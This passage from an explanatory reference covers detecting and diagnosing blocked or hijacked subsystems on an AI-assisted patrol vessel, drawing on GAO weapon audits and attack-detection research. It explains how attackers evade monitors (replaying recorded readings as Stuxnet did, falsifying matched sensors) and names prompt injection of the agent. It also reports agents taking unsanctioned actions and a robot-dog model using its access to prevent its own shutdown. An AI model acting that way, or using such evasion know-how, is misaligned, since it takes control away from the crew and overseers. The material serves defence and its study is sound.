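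The rates from these tests do not transfer to agents in other settings. Agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of the British runs, but the institute had set them cybersecurity tasks, enabled internet access and switched off the developers' filters for cyber misuse. An agent that steers a patrol boat has a different task, different tools and probably a different model, so its rate could be far higher or lower.

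### Frontier models and weapons

The companies that build the most advanced models do not reject autonomous weapons in principle. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that frontier models are not yet reliable enough to power them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models.

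Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI says it will enforce this partly by running its models only in the cloud and keeping them off "edge devices", which include computers inside weapons. The argument is that an autonomous weapon needs its model on board in battle because an enemy can easily cut the link to a data centre.

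Critics reply that a model can contribute to an attack from a data centre. Drones of the kind used in Ukraine often carry a small vision model that judges targets in a split second, while other processing happens in the cloud. According to Transformer, Anthropic rejects a sharp distinction between models in the cloud and models on the device, because battlefield networks can connect drones to data centres. A source told The Verge that OpenAI's classifiers, programs that screen how people use its models, could not confirm that a human had reviewed a decision to attack.

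The critics have the better argument about command authority, because running a model in the cloud does not determine which subsystems may obey it. The patrol vessel's agent could run in a data centre and still send a firing request by satellite if the builder gave it a channel to the weapon controller. However, the commitment makes it harder to use OpenAI's models in a drone that has to fight without a communications link, and it lets the company withdraw the model.

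That last power creates a different risk. If the vessel relied on a cloud model to steer, the company could cut off its steering, and so could anyone who jammed the satellite link, which the White House memorandum tells agencies to prevent. A navy that accepted cloud-only models would therefore need a local controller or a crew able to take the helm immediately.

### Drones reported to attack without supervision

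The war in Ukraine has produced the most prominent reports of weapons that choose their own targets. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a report from 10 June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had used ten "Terminator" drones to find and attack targets without human involvement. The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said the drones had lost their communications link and relied on the AI aboard. They reportedly killed Russian soldiers.

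In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had flown fully autonomously.

Both reports are uncertain. The first relies on the account of a developer, who has a commercial interest in making the product look impressive. The second is an inference about the drone's behaviour from its parts. The missing antenna suggests that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but does not show whether it chose its victims or was heading for a place that someone had selected before launch.

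Even if both reports are accurate, neither describes unauthorised control as this reference uses the term. People apparently built the drones to attack without a communications link and then launched them, so they delegated the decision to attack. Evidence of unauthorised control would have to show that a drone broke a limit its operators had set, such as an area or a class of target, or that it kept attacking after a valid order to stop. Neither report describes such a limit or order. The civilian deaths may still have been unlawful, and the people who delegated the decision may be responsible for them.

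The Bumblebee, another type of drone in Ukraine, keeps a person involved for longer. A human selects the target, and the drone can then complete the attack by itself. The Pentagon's directive would class it as semi-autonomous. The operator of a drone with no antenna cannot withdraw authority after launch, so any limits on where, when and what it may attack must be built in beforehand.

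## Government audits of weapon systems

Armed forces disclose even less about their weapons than AI companies do about their agents, but government auditors can read the test reports and question the people who run each programme. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined the cybersecurity of American weapons and, more recently, the military's AI projects.

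### The 2018 review

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) was GAO's first report on how the Department of Defense protects new weapons from hackers. The auditors read reports on selected tests from 2012 to 2017, in which military test teams attacked weapons that were in the later stages of development. They also interviewed officials from nine large programmes, the test organisations and the National Security Agency.

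GAO concluded that nearly all the major programmes tested in those years had weaknesses that an enemy could use to disrupt a mission. The Pentagon office that oversees such tests reported in 2017 that the tests consistently revealed weaknesses this serious.

In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. These times show how little skill some of the attacks required, though a test official told GAO that they mean little because a determined attacker could spend months or years on a system. In some tests, simply scanning a system shut down parts of it, and one team had to stop for safety reasons after scanning. An attacker can therefore block a crew's commands without first taking control of the system.

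Once inside, the teams could often move through a system and give themselves more rights until they controlled some or all of it. One weapon assigned rights by role, as the patrol vessel's access matrix does, but this gave little protection because the weapon sent its internal messages unencrypted. An ordinary user could read an administrator's password in them and log in as the administrator.

Some programmes had not fixed known weaknesses. In one test, the team took control of a weapon using weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, after the programme had corrected only 1 of 20. Officials said they had a solution but it had not been implemented, and they blamed the contractor. That figure covers only one weapon, but another team exploited ten weaknesses that earlier assessments had identified.

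Security flaws in weapons are also slow to fix. Officials from one programme said they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but that fully testing an update could take months. The delay can be reasonable, because a faulty update to a gun's software could stop it from firing, just as an attacker could.

Many programme officials nevertheless believed their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons had never been tested. They pointed to the protective measures they had installed. Others called the tests unrealistic because the testers received more information than an enemy would have. The test organisations replied that an enemy has more time and money. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. A single attacker working 40-hour weeks for six months would have about 25 times as long.

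The tests also generally left out industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery such as a ship's engines and fire-suppression equipment. The results therefore provide little evidence about the patrol vessel's engines, and an attack on them could leave the ship drifting.

### Attacks that looked like ordinary faults

Operators often failed to notice the test teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks. Another deliberately made no attempt to hide and also went undetected. In other tests, GAO found out why the operators missed the attack.

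| What happened | Why the operators missed it |
|---|---|
| The test team restarted the system, which briefly stopped it from doing its job | Unexplained crashes were normal for that system |
| An intrusion detector correctly identified the team's activity | The detector was always "red", so operators had stopped reacting to it |
| System logs recorded the team's activity | Nobody reviewed the logs, and one system had no written procedure for doing so |

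In the last two rows, the equipment recorded or detected the attack, but the information did not reach anyone who would act on it, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped.

Knowing about an attack did not always help either. In one test, operators saw the intrusion attempts and tried to block them, but the team easily bypassed the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the weapon. A ship at sea might wait days for that help.

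### Why an unreliable machine hides an attack

A crash is a useful sign of an intruder only if crashes are otherwise rare. Suppose the patrol vessel's weapon controller restarts by itself 50 times a year, and an intruder causes one more restart. The crew would have no reason to investigate that one in particular. If the controller normally restarted once a year, a second restart in the same month would stand out. An alarm that is always red is the extreme case, because it looks the same whether or not an intruder is present.

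A crew that has restarted a faulty controller dozens of times will probably restart it again without reporting the problem. The gun then works, which seems to confirm that the cause was a fault, but the restart may have erased evidence of another cause. An intruder who knows the ship's usual faults can imitate them so that the weapons officer mistakes a compromise for a malfunction, for example by making a sensor appear to fail in the way it often does.

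Fixing common faults therefore helps a crew detect attacks, even if it doesn't keep intruders out. The builder can also set up a log that records every restart and its cause, and that the restarted computer cannot change. Likewise, if an AI agent at the helm often chooses odd headings for no clear reason, the crew is less likely to notice when someone has hijacked it.

Secrecy also makes diagnosis harder. According to GAO, the military usually classifies weaknesses in weapons in service as Top Secret or higher. Some operators lack the clearance to read about them, and some Navy ships have no facilities to receive or store such material. A crew might therefore never learn that attackers can produce a fault it sees every week. Experts also told GAO that designers can repeat flawed designs in new weapons because they do not know those designs caused weaknesses elsewhere. The military has good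 reason for secrecy, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but it could still tell crews which faults to report rather than simply reset.

### Security missing from the contract

GAO returned to the subject in March 2021 with *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, which found that selected programmes had carried out or planned more security testing during development than earlier programmes had. The remaining problem was in the contracts. GAO points out that a contractor is responsible only for meeting the terms written in them.

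The auditors looked at five programmes: a radar, an anti-jamming device, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. Defense Daily reports that three had no cybersecurity requirements when the government awarded the contract. None of the five contracts set criteria for judging whether the finished product met its security requirements. According to HSToday, contractors told GAO that requests often contained general phrases, such as "be cyber resilient", that did not tell them what to design.

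Nextgov's *Air Force Only Service to Develop Cybersecurity Requirements for Weapon Systems Contracts* (2021) reports that only the Air Force had guidance on including cybersecurity in weapon contracts. According to Air Force Times' *Pentagon struggles to add cybersecurity to weapon contracts, watchdog finds* (2021), GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps write their own guidance covering requirements, acceptance criteria and verification.

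For the patrol vessel, the requirement might be that nothing the AI agent sends can reach the weapon interlock. The acceptance criterion could let the navy refuse the ship if a test team with full control of the agent's computer got a single message through to the interlock in four weeks. The verification clause would name the team and require it to repeat the test after every major update. If the contract only listed protective measures, the navy would repeat the mistake of the officials who took such a list as proof of security.

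A navy that buys an AI agent on poor terms may also fail to warn the next buyer. GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Department of Defense. It recommended that all four require officials to collect lessons from such purchases systematically, and the agencies agreed.

### Ten military AI projects in 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines whether the department follows its own principles for AI. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets of "Responsible AI" on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in the article carried by KJZZ that the tenets came in a memo, not a department instruction. They are therefore weaker than Directive 3000.09, which has a formal approval process.

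GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including projects on automatic target recognition and agentic AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) dates the survey to the summer of 2025 and gives the full breakdown of the answers on risks and monitoring.

| Subject | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
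| Requirements aligned with the tenets | Four reported that theirs were not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |

The first row doesn't show that the four projects with no identified risks are safer, because the six teams that had identified risks may have looked more carefully. Czyz also noted that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of the missing requirements and undecided plans.

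The answers on monitoring matter most for unauthorised control, because an AI agent may behave well in testing and then exceed its permissions in untested conditions. In the earlier tests, operators had logs of the attacks but did not read them. If nobody plans to monitor an AI system's outputs, it may be nobody's job to read them.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), from a little-known news site, describes two further problems in the survey responses. The Air Force said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, and the Marine Corps said that tools for applying the tenets were unavailable on classified systems. If the site's account is right, the lack of transparency would affect a crew directly, because an investigator who cannot examine a model will struggle to explain why it chose a particular heading.

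Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for the tenets had filled 3 of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for Responsible AI were incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap.

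GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter setting out its duties and how often it meets, and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both but had carried out neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Its officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. GAO also urged Congress to order the department to carry out earlier recommendations, such as defining who is responsible for what in its AI work.

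Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". His argument counts against long reviews of each weapon but only weakly against these two recommendations, since writing a charter and hiring up to seven people would delay few weapons. GAO also believes that enough staff would help the department adopt AI faster, according to Military Times.

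The survey cannot show how common these problems are. The department knew of 378 AI uses in February 2026, and its officials thought the real number was probably higher. GAO did not pick the ten at random and warns against generalising from them, and even a random sample of ten would be too small to give a reliable rate. The answers also came from the project offices, whereas the 2018 findings came from teams that had attacked the weapons. The most secret projects are the hardest to count, and in 2022 GAO found that the department's inventory of AI activities left out classified ones.

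### Partitions in the audits

None of these GAO reviews measures how much partitions help. The test teams moved easily through weapons, which suggests that many had weak internal barriers. But the 2018 report does not compare partitioned weapons with unpartitioned ones, so it is unclear whether the weapon that a team took control of in a day had no partitions, badly configured ones, or good ones that the team never needed to cross.

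Readers cannot fill this gap from other sources, because GAO withheld the names of the weapons and deliberately left some examples vague. The weapon in question could have been a ship, an aircraft or a radio. GAO planned to give Congress a classified briefing. The tests took place during development, so some of the weaknesses may have been fixed before the weapons entered service.

Test teams could collect the missing evidence by recording which subsystem they started in, which others they reached and whether a partition separated them. Attacking the same weapon before and after engineers partition it would give better evidence, because other differences between weapons would not affect the result. GAO could publish the totals without naming any weapon.

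## Research on detecting and diagnosing a blocked subsystem

Operators in GAO's tests often mistook an attack for an ordinary crash. Engineers have several ways to give a crew better evidence. Most are good at detecting a misbehaving subsystem but much worse at showing whether a fault or an intruder is the cause.

*Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of research on computer-controlled machines, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is a wrong signal from a sensor, an actuator or a program. An error is the wrong estimate of the machine's state that results. A failure occurs when the error breaks a requirement for safety or for the mission. On the patrol vessel, a false reading from the gun-angle sensor is a fault. The interlock then calculates that the barrel points at the wheelhouse, which is an error, and the blocked shot is a failure. A corroded connector or an intruder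 could start the same sequence.

### Checks on individual parts

A heartbeat is a short message that a computer sends at regular intervals while it is running. If the weapon controller sends one every second and the console raises an alarm after three missed messages, the crew learns of a crash within about four seconds. A watchdog timer is a separate counter inside the computer that restarts the machine unless the program resets it in time.

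Both methods catch a frozen program but can't show that a running program is doing its job. A compromised weapon controller could send its heartbeats on time while discarding every order to fire. The watchdog should save a record of the computer's state before each restart.

Some of this monitoring is already compulsory on commercial ships. *UR E26* (2022), a set of cyber-security rules from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), requires builders to show that a disconnected network link raises an alarm and leaves a record. Marine Link (2024) reports that the rules apply to new ships contracted from 1 July 2024, so older ships may lack these alarms. IACS's *Requirements concerning electrical and electronic installations* (2023) lists a separate requirement for failure detection in steering controls.

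In a built-in test, a computer checks itself, for example by writing a known pattern to its memory and reading it back. The test finds only the kinds of fault its designer expected, and a compromised computer can report a pass. IACS warns that diagnostic functions can affect a system's performance, so a crew should not start one during an engagement.

Independent sensing checks a subsystem without relying on the suspect computer. A second sensor on the rudder shaft sends the rudder angle to the bridge on its own cable, bypassing the navigation computer and the steering controller. If the officer orders 10 degrees and the controller reports 10 but the second sensor reads 2, something is wrong. The second sensor also needs its own power supply, or one electrical fault could disable both sensors.

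Software attestation checks which program a computer has loaded. A protected chip calculates and signs a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. A second computer compares the hash with the approved value. This second computer includes a new random number in each request, which the chip must sign along with the hash, to prevent an intruder from sending an old answer.

Attestation does not show that an approved program is behaving well. Prompt injection can redirect the AI agent without changing any of its files, so the agent would still pass. Authorised updates also change the hash, so a ship with an outdated list of approved values would raise a false alarm.

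A tamper-evident log links its entries so that nobody can quietly change one. Each entry *n* carries a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous hash:

hash(n) = H(entry n, hash(n − 1))

If someone alters entry 40 in a hash-chained log, the hashes of that entry and every later one no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the ship should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate recorder. If it does this every ten minutes, an intruder could rewrite at most the last ten minutes of entries unnoticed. The log cannot prevent false entries, such as a compromised controller recording that no order arrived when one did.

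Someone also has to read the log, which nobody did in some of GAO's tests. Under IACS's rules, the shipowner must show at the first annual survey that people routinely inspect the security records.

### Comparing the ship with a model

Some faults and attacks show up only as a mismatch between readings. A monitor can look for these by predicting each reading from a model of the ship and recent commands. The difference is the residual:

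r = y − ŷ

Here y is the sensor's reading and ŷ is the predicted output. Suppose the model predicts a rudder angle of 10 degrees and the sensor reads 10.4. The residual is 0.4 degrees, which ordinary noise could easily explain if its standard deviation σ is 0.5 degrees.

The chi-squared test turns residuals into an alarm. For one sensor, the monitor adds up the squared residuals from the last N checks, each divided by the variance of the noise:

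g = Σ (r/σ)²

The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues give the general form, which also accounts for correlated noise across sensors, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*.

The designer sets the threshold by choosing a false-alarm rate. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a single check, the threshold is about 15.1, so the rudder reading must be almost 2 degrees off to trigger an alarm. A steady error of 1.5 degrees adds 9 per check and would usually go undetected. Over ten checks, the threshold rises to about 35.6, but the same error adds 90, so the monitor detects it. A longer window therefore reveals smaller errors but takes longer.

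A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds low, but a day has 86,400 seconds. At one check a second, the crew can expect:

86,400 × 1/10,000 ≈ 9 false alarms a day

If a real attack came once a year and the monitor always caught it, the crew would see more than 3,000 false alarms for each real attack. They would soon treat the monitor like the intrusion detector in GAO's tests that was always red. To get one false alarm a month, the designer would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 2.6 million, which would require a higher threshold that misses more small errors.

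The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test checks for deviations that last. At each check, the monitor adds the deviation score, minus a small allowance, to a running total that cannot fall below zero. With an allowance of 0.05 and an alarm level of 3, a score that stays at 0.5 raises an alarm on the seventh check, while a single spike of 2.5 does not. A brief attack can therefore go undetected.

### Attacks that leave normal readings

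No choice of threshold catches every attack. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, proved a limit for machines that linear equations describe. Let y(x, u, t) be the readings at time t when the machine starts in state x and the attacker applies signal u. The attack is undetectable exactly when, for some pair of starting states x₁ and x₂ and at every moment t:

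y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t)

The zero on the right means there is no attack, so an attack is undetectable if it produces the same readings as some attack-free run. A monitor that receives the same readings in both cases must give the same output.

If an intruder turns the patrol vessel's rudder 5 degrees and subtracts 5 degrees from the rudder reading, the reading does not change, but the compass shows the turn. To hide the turn, the intruder must also falsify the compass and the satellite position, and make all three readings fit one plausible voyage. A magnetic compass with no cable would still show the turn, and a lookout who can see the coast would notice it.

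Pasqualetti and colleagues also found that a monitor with a model of how the ship should move over time can detect many attacks that act only on the ship's motion, such as a push on the rudder. A monitor that only checks whether simultaneous readings agree with each other cannot detect any attack of this kind.

Finding the altered parts is harder than detecting that something is wrong. An attack on *k* parts can be mistaken for a different attack on *k* or fewer parts only if there is an undetectable attack on at most 2*k* parts. If every undetectable attack on the vessel required altering at least three parts, the monitor could in principle always identify a single altered part, but two altered parts might be confused with another pair.

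The theorem describes the worst case because it assumes an attacker who knows the machine's equations and exact state. Real intruders know less, but Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that an attacker can also hide small changes in the noise of real sensors.

### Recorded readings and random test signals

An attacker can evade a monitor without knowing the system's equations by recording normal readings and playing them back during the attack. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares this to intruders replaying security-camera video. The Stuxnet worm used this method at an Iranian uranium plant. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and looped them while the centrifuges tore themselves apart.

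Replay works best when the machine is in a steady state. Readings recorded while a ship holds a steady course have the average and noise expected of that ship on that course, so replaying them keeps the residuals looking normal even as the ship turns.

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed using a random test signal to detect the replay of recorded sensor readings. The controller adds a small, secret, random change to each command. Replayed readings can then be detected because they show the effects of old changes instead of the latest ones. The signal serves the same purpose as the fresh random number in software attestation.

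On the patrol vessel, the navigation computer could randomly add or subtract half a degree from each rudder command. The monitor multiplies each change by the difference between the rudder reading and the planned angle, then adds up the results. If the sensor noise is also half a degree, the total after 100 commands averages 25 for genuine readings and 0 for recorded ones, with a random spread of about 3. A threshold halfway between these averages would rarely mistake recorded readings for genuine ones, or the reverse.

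The extra movement wears the steering gear and makes the course less exact. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) therefore treats detection as a trade-off against control performance. In one simulation of water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues accepted a 5% probability of false alarm and a 30% increase in control cost, a standard measure that combines how far a system strays from its target with how much control effort it uses. At one check a second, a 5% probability would produce 4,320 false alarms a day.

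The test signal can come from the actuator instead of the main controller. In *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Satchidanandan and Kumar have the actuator add a random signal that is kept secret from the sensor, so a malicious sensor cannot distort its readings much without being detected. The steering gear could add such a signal even if an intruder controlled the rudder sensor.

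Researchers have also tried test signals on physical machines. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) compared four methods, and only test signals could detect a certain class of attacks on a real system. The other methods, including the chi-squared and CUSUM tests, missed them. *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2020) extended the method to changing speeds and turns, and detected replay attacks in repeated runs of a one-tenth-scale rover. A ship that often alters course would need this extension.

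Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that adding a random signal does not change which attacks are undetectable in their model. Because the model is linear, the signal changes the readings of an attacked run and its matching attack-free run by the same amount, so the two still match. A random signal can still reveal a replay attack because replay is less sophisticated than the worst-case attack the theorem covers.

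To detect attackers who know the model, Weerakkody and colleagues propose attaching an extra system to the machine, with its own sensors and behaviour that changes secretly. An attacker who disturbs the machine also disturbs the extra system but cannot calculate what that system's sensors should show. In simulation, this easily revealed an attacker who did not know the secret changes, but not one who did.

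Random signals suit a rudder better than a gun, because the crew can move the barrel slightly at random but cannot fire random shots to check the release line. They have to test the line without ammunition, and an intruder may behave well during the test if it runs at the same time every day.

### Results from industrial testbeds

Recent detection research mostly uses recordings from industrial plants. The best-known dataset, SWaT, comes from a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore with 51 sensors and actuators. The dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days of attacks. Papers count either 36 or 41 attacks, so scores out of different totals may refer to the same recording.

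Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Digital Twin Degradation*, trained a neural network on normal data to predict sensor readings up to ten time steps ahead, then applied CUSUM to a score of how unusual the prediction errors were. They tested the detector on two industrial testbeds, SWaT and HAI, and on BATADAL, a simulated water network. They repeated each test with the neural network's data arriving ten steps late.

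| Recording | Data | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | On time | 35 of 35 | 1.38% | 22 |
| SWaT | Late | 35 of 35 | 1.65% | 26 |
| HAI | On time | 48 of 50 | 0.48% | 28 |
| HAI | Late | 49 of 50 | 1.67% | 44 |
| BATADAL | On time | 2 of 5 | 0.50% | 10 |
| BATADAL | Late | 4 of 5 | 1.67% | 12 |

The detection figures are less impressive than they look. The detector holds each alarm for 10 steps and then waits 50 before it can raise another, so it can start an alarm on at most one step in 60 (1.67%). If the false-alarm rate counts new alarms per time step, as the paper's definition suggests, then when data arrived late the detector raised alarms in normal operation almost as often as its settings allowed. A device that ignored the sensors and raised an alarm every 60 steps would also detect every attack lasting at least 60 steps, after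 about 30 steps on average.

Detection on BATADAL rose from two attacks to four when data arrived late. Kampourakis and colleagues suggest that late data can make attacks easier to see, but more frequent alarms could explain the increase just as well. The result on HAI with data on time is stronger evidence, since the detector caught 48 of 50 attacks with about one false alarm every 208 steps. On a ship that checked once a second, that rate would still mean about 415 false alarms a day.

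Scoring rules can also overstate how well a detector works. In *SRLR* (2025), one detector tested on a power-grid controller had an F1 score of 0.72 when each moment counted separately. F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of attack moments that the detector caught, and 1 is perfect. The same detector scored 0.99 under a common rule that counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. SWaT includes a disruption lasting ten hours, and under this rule a single chance alarm during it would count as detecting all ten hours.

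Even normal readings change over time. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) left SWaT's chemical sensors out of its detector's training because their normal values had shifted by up to 18 standard deviations between recordings. The patrol vessel would have similar trouble as its hull gathered weed and its engines wore down. It also turns, accelerates and meets waves, so its normal behaviour is harder to learn than a water plant's. None of these results gives a detection rate for a ship's steering or gun.

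### Telling an attack from a fault

If the detector correctly finds a problem with the gun-angle reading, the crew still has to find out whether to replace the sensor or look for an intruder. The detector by Kampourakis and colleagues does not attempt this. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) treats a genuine failure as a special case of an attack, because both change the same equations. No analysis of the readings alone can distinguish a worn sensor from an intruder if both produce the same readings.

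Detectors can also identify the wrong part as faulty. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) attributes this to methods that learn which readings usually change together but not which change causes the other. If the rudder sticks, the heading and the engine load both change, and a detector may report an engine fault.

A random test signal can distinguish some faults from replay attacks, in which an attacker substitutes recorded readings for live ones, according to Weerakkody and colleagues. A sensor that reads 2 degrees too high still shows the latest test movements, while a recording does not. A dead sensor doesn't show them either, but its reading usually stays constant. Network records can reveal other attacks, and *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) notes that a detector needs both physical readings and network traffic because an attack may appear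 in only one of them.

*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for telling faults from attacks in systems that manage solar panels and batteries. The method starts from the suspicious measurement named in an incident report, then traces the program backwards to find where the value came from and forwards to find which commands it influenced. After removing less important steps, it compares the logged events along those paths with patterns typical of faults and of attacks.

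On the patrol vessel, the same method might trace a false gun angle to either the sensor's cable or a settings file. If the log showed that someone had changed the file an hour earlier, the crew would have a reason to suspect an intruder, which they could not get from any reading.

The evidence for the method is five case studies of false data, system faults and attacks on a program's memory. One examines conditions in which the method identifies the wrong cause. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The method also needs trustworthy logs and access to the program's code, which a navy may not have for a commercial AI model. It is only partly automatic, although Ahsan and colleagues expect it to be much faster than the manual analysis that power companies use now.

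### When the gun does not fire or the rudder does not answer

A crew can narrow down the cause by following the command along its route. At each step, the crew needs evidence that does not depend on the part being checked.

| Question | Witness for the gun | Witness for the rudder |
|---|---|---|
| Did the console send the command? | Recorder on the console's outgoing line | Recorder on the console's outgoing line |
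| Did the next computer receive it? | Recorder at the weapon controller's end of the line | Recorder at the navigation computer's end of the line |
| Was the sender authorised? | Signed watch list and the position of the mode switch | Lamp wired directly to the switch that assigns the helm |
| Did a rule inhibit it? | Mechanical pointer for the gun's angle; the maintenance lock itself | Paper chart and a separate depth sounder |
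| Did the signal pass to the actuator? | Independent sensor on the interlock's output | Pressure gauge on the steering gear |
| Did the actuator carry it out? | Crew member watching the gun | Pointer on the rudder shaft; magnetic compass |

If the sender was not authorised, the likely cause is a mode error, such as an unfinished handover. If a rule forbade the action and the witness confirms the condition, the refusal was correct. If the interlock reports a barrel pointing at the wheelhouse but the mechanical pointer shows it well clear, the interlock is working from a false angle because of a malfunction or a compromise.

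A crew in a hurry can start near the middle of the sequence, with the pressure gauge. If it shows that the steering gear received a signal and tried to move, the command probably got through the earlier steps and the trouble is mechanical. If the gauge does not move, the crew can ignore the rudder and check the earlier steps. With a shoal ahead, they should first take control of the steering another way and find the cause afterwards.

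### A worked example with probabilities

Sources of evidence may conflict without establishing why a subsystem is blocked. Suppose the gun does not fire. From experience, the crew would put the chance of a correct inhibition at 60%, a mode error at 20%, a malfunction at 19% and a compromise at 1%. The console shows "ready", but an independent sensor on the interlock shows "locked".

The crew now needs the probability of seeing this contradiction under each cause. A correct inhibition should appear on the console, so the contradiction is rare, say 1%. A mode error or a malfunction might produce it 5% of the time. An intruder who wants to hide the block would often produce it, say 60% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood, then divides by the total:

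| Cause | Starting probability | Likelihood of the contradiction | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | 60% | 0.01 | 0.0060 | 19% |
| Mode error | 20% | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 32% |
| Malfunction | 19% | 0.05 | 0.0095 | 30% |
| Compromise | 1% | 0.60 | 0.0060 | 19% |

The products add up to 0.0315. The chance of a compromise has risen from 1% to 19%, but mode error and malfunction are each still more likely. A crew that announced a cyber-attack would probably be wrong, but ruling one out would be a large risk.

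Another independent check can change these probabilities. Suppose the engineer compares the interlock's conditions with a signed copy kept in a safe. The probability of a mismatch might be 0.01 if the cause is an inhibition or a mode error, 0.05 if it is a malfunction and 0.5 if it is a compromise. A mismatch would then raise the chance of a compromise to about 83%, while a match would lower it to about 11%.

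All these numbers are invented, and a real crew would have little data for the starting probabilities. If the starting probability of a compromise were 0.1% instead of 1%, the contradiction would raise it to only about 2%. The second update assumes the checks are independent. If an intruder could have altered the signed copy too, a match would be less reassuring.

The crew does not need to be sure before acting. If there is a 19% chance that the event is a real compromise, a precaution is worthwhile when missing a compromise would be more than about four times as bad as taking the precaution unnecessarily. Copying the log easily meets that test, but disconnecting the navigation computer in a narrow channel might not.

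### Responding without destroying the evidence

IACS requires the shipowner to prepare an incident response plan with instructions set out in advance, and notes that the plan must be simple to be effective. It also recommends that the plan explain how to keep essential functions running, for example by switching to a standby unit. *Rules on Cyber Security* (2024), published by Bureau Veritas, a society that certifies ships, covers local or manual operation, network isolation and a fallback to a "minimal risk condition".

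The crew should first isolate the suspect part. Unplugging its network cable is usually better than switching it off, because its memory may hold traces of the cause. A person should make this decision. IACS allows intrusion detectors only if they are passive and cannot trigger protective functions that affect a system's performance. Otherwise an attacker could shut down the steering by setting off the detector.

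Control then passes to a local station. For the rudder, this could be a hand-operated valve in the steering compartment, with a telephone line to the bridge that is separate from the ship's network. The gun's local station should request a shot through the same interlock, because a local trigger that bypassed it would remove the protection against an unauthorised shot. If the interlock is the suspect part, the gun must not be fired until the crew can switch to a verified spare, and the ship may have to escape by manoeuvring.

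Evidence disappears quickly, so unless the ship is in immediate danger, the crew should copy the logs, photograph the displays and write down the time before restarting anything. They should also save everything the AI agent has recently read, in case it includes planted text. The engineer can then restore the part from a known good copy and test the whole firing path without ammunition before returning it to service. If the engineer restores the software without finding how the intruder got in, the problem may recur.

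The suspect AI agent should not diagnose itself. Planted text that changed the ship's heading could also shape the agent's explanation of the change. To run the diagnosis, the agent would also need access to logs and test programs it does not otherwise need. The model on Palisade Research's robot dog sometimes used such access to prevent its own shutdown. The crew can still ask the agent what it read and why it turned, but should check the answer against the saved inputs before relying on it.

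A different AI system could help search the logs if it worked from copies and had no channel to the ship's controls. It should not be another instance of the suspect model, because the same planted text could mislead both.

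## Investigations of machines that did not obey their crews

Accident investigators sometimes have the time and records to find out why a machine did not obey its crew. Four well-documented cases are a Patriot missile battery in 1991, the destroyer USS John S. McCain in 2017, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, and the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. None involved a modern AI agent, and only the plant had an intruder, but they show how people reason when a machine does not do what they expect, and what misleads them.

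### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was guarding the nearby air base but did not engage the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to how the battery's computer measured time.

When the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the missile would be next. It then looked for the missile only in that area, called the range gate.

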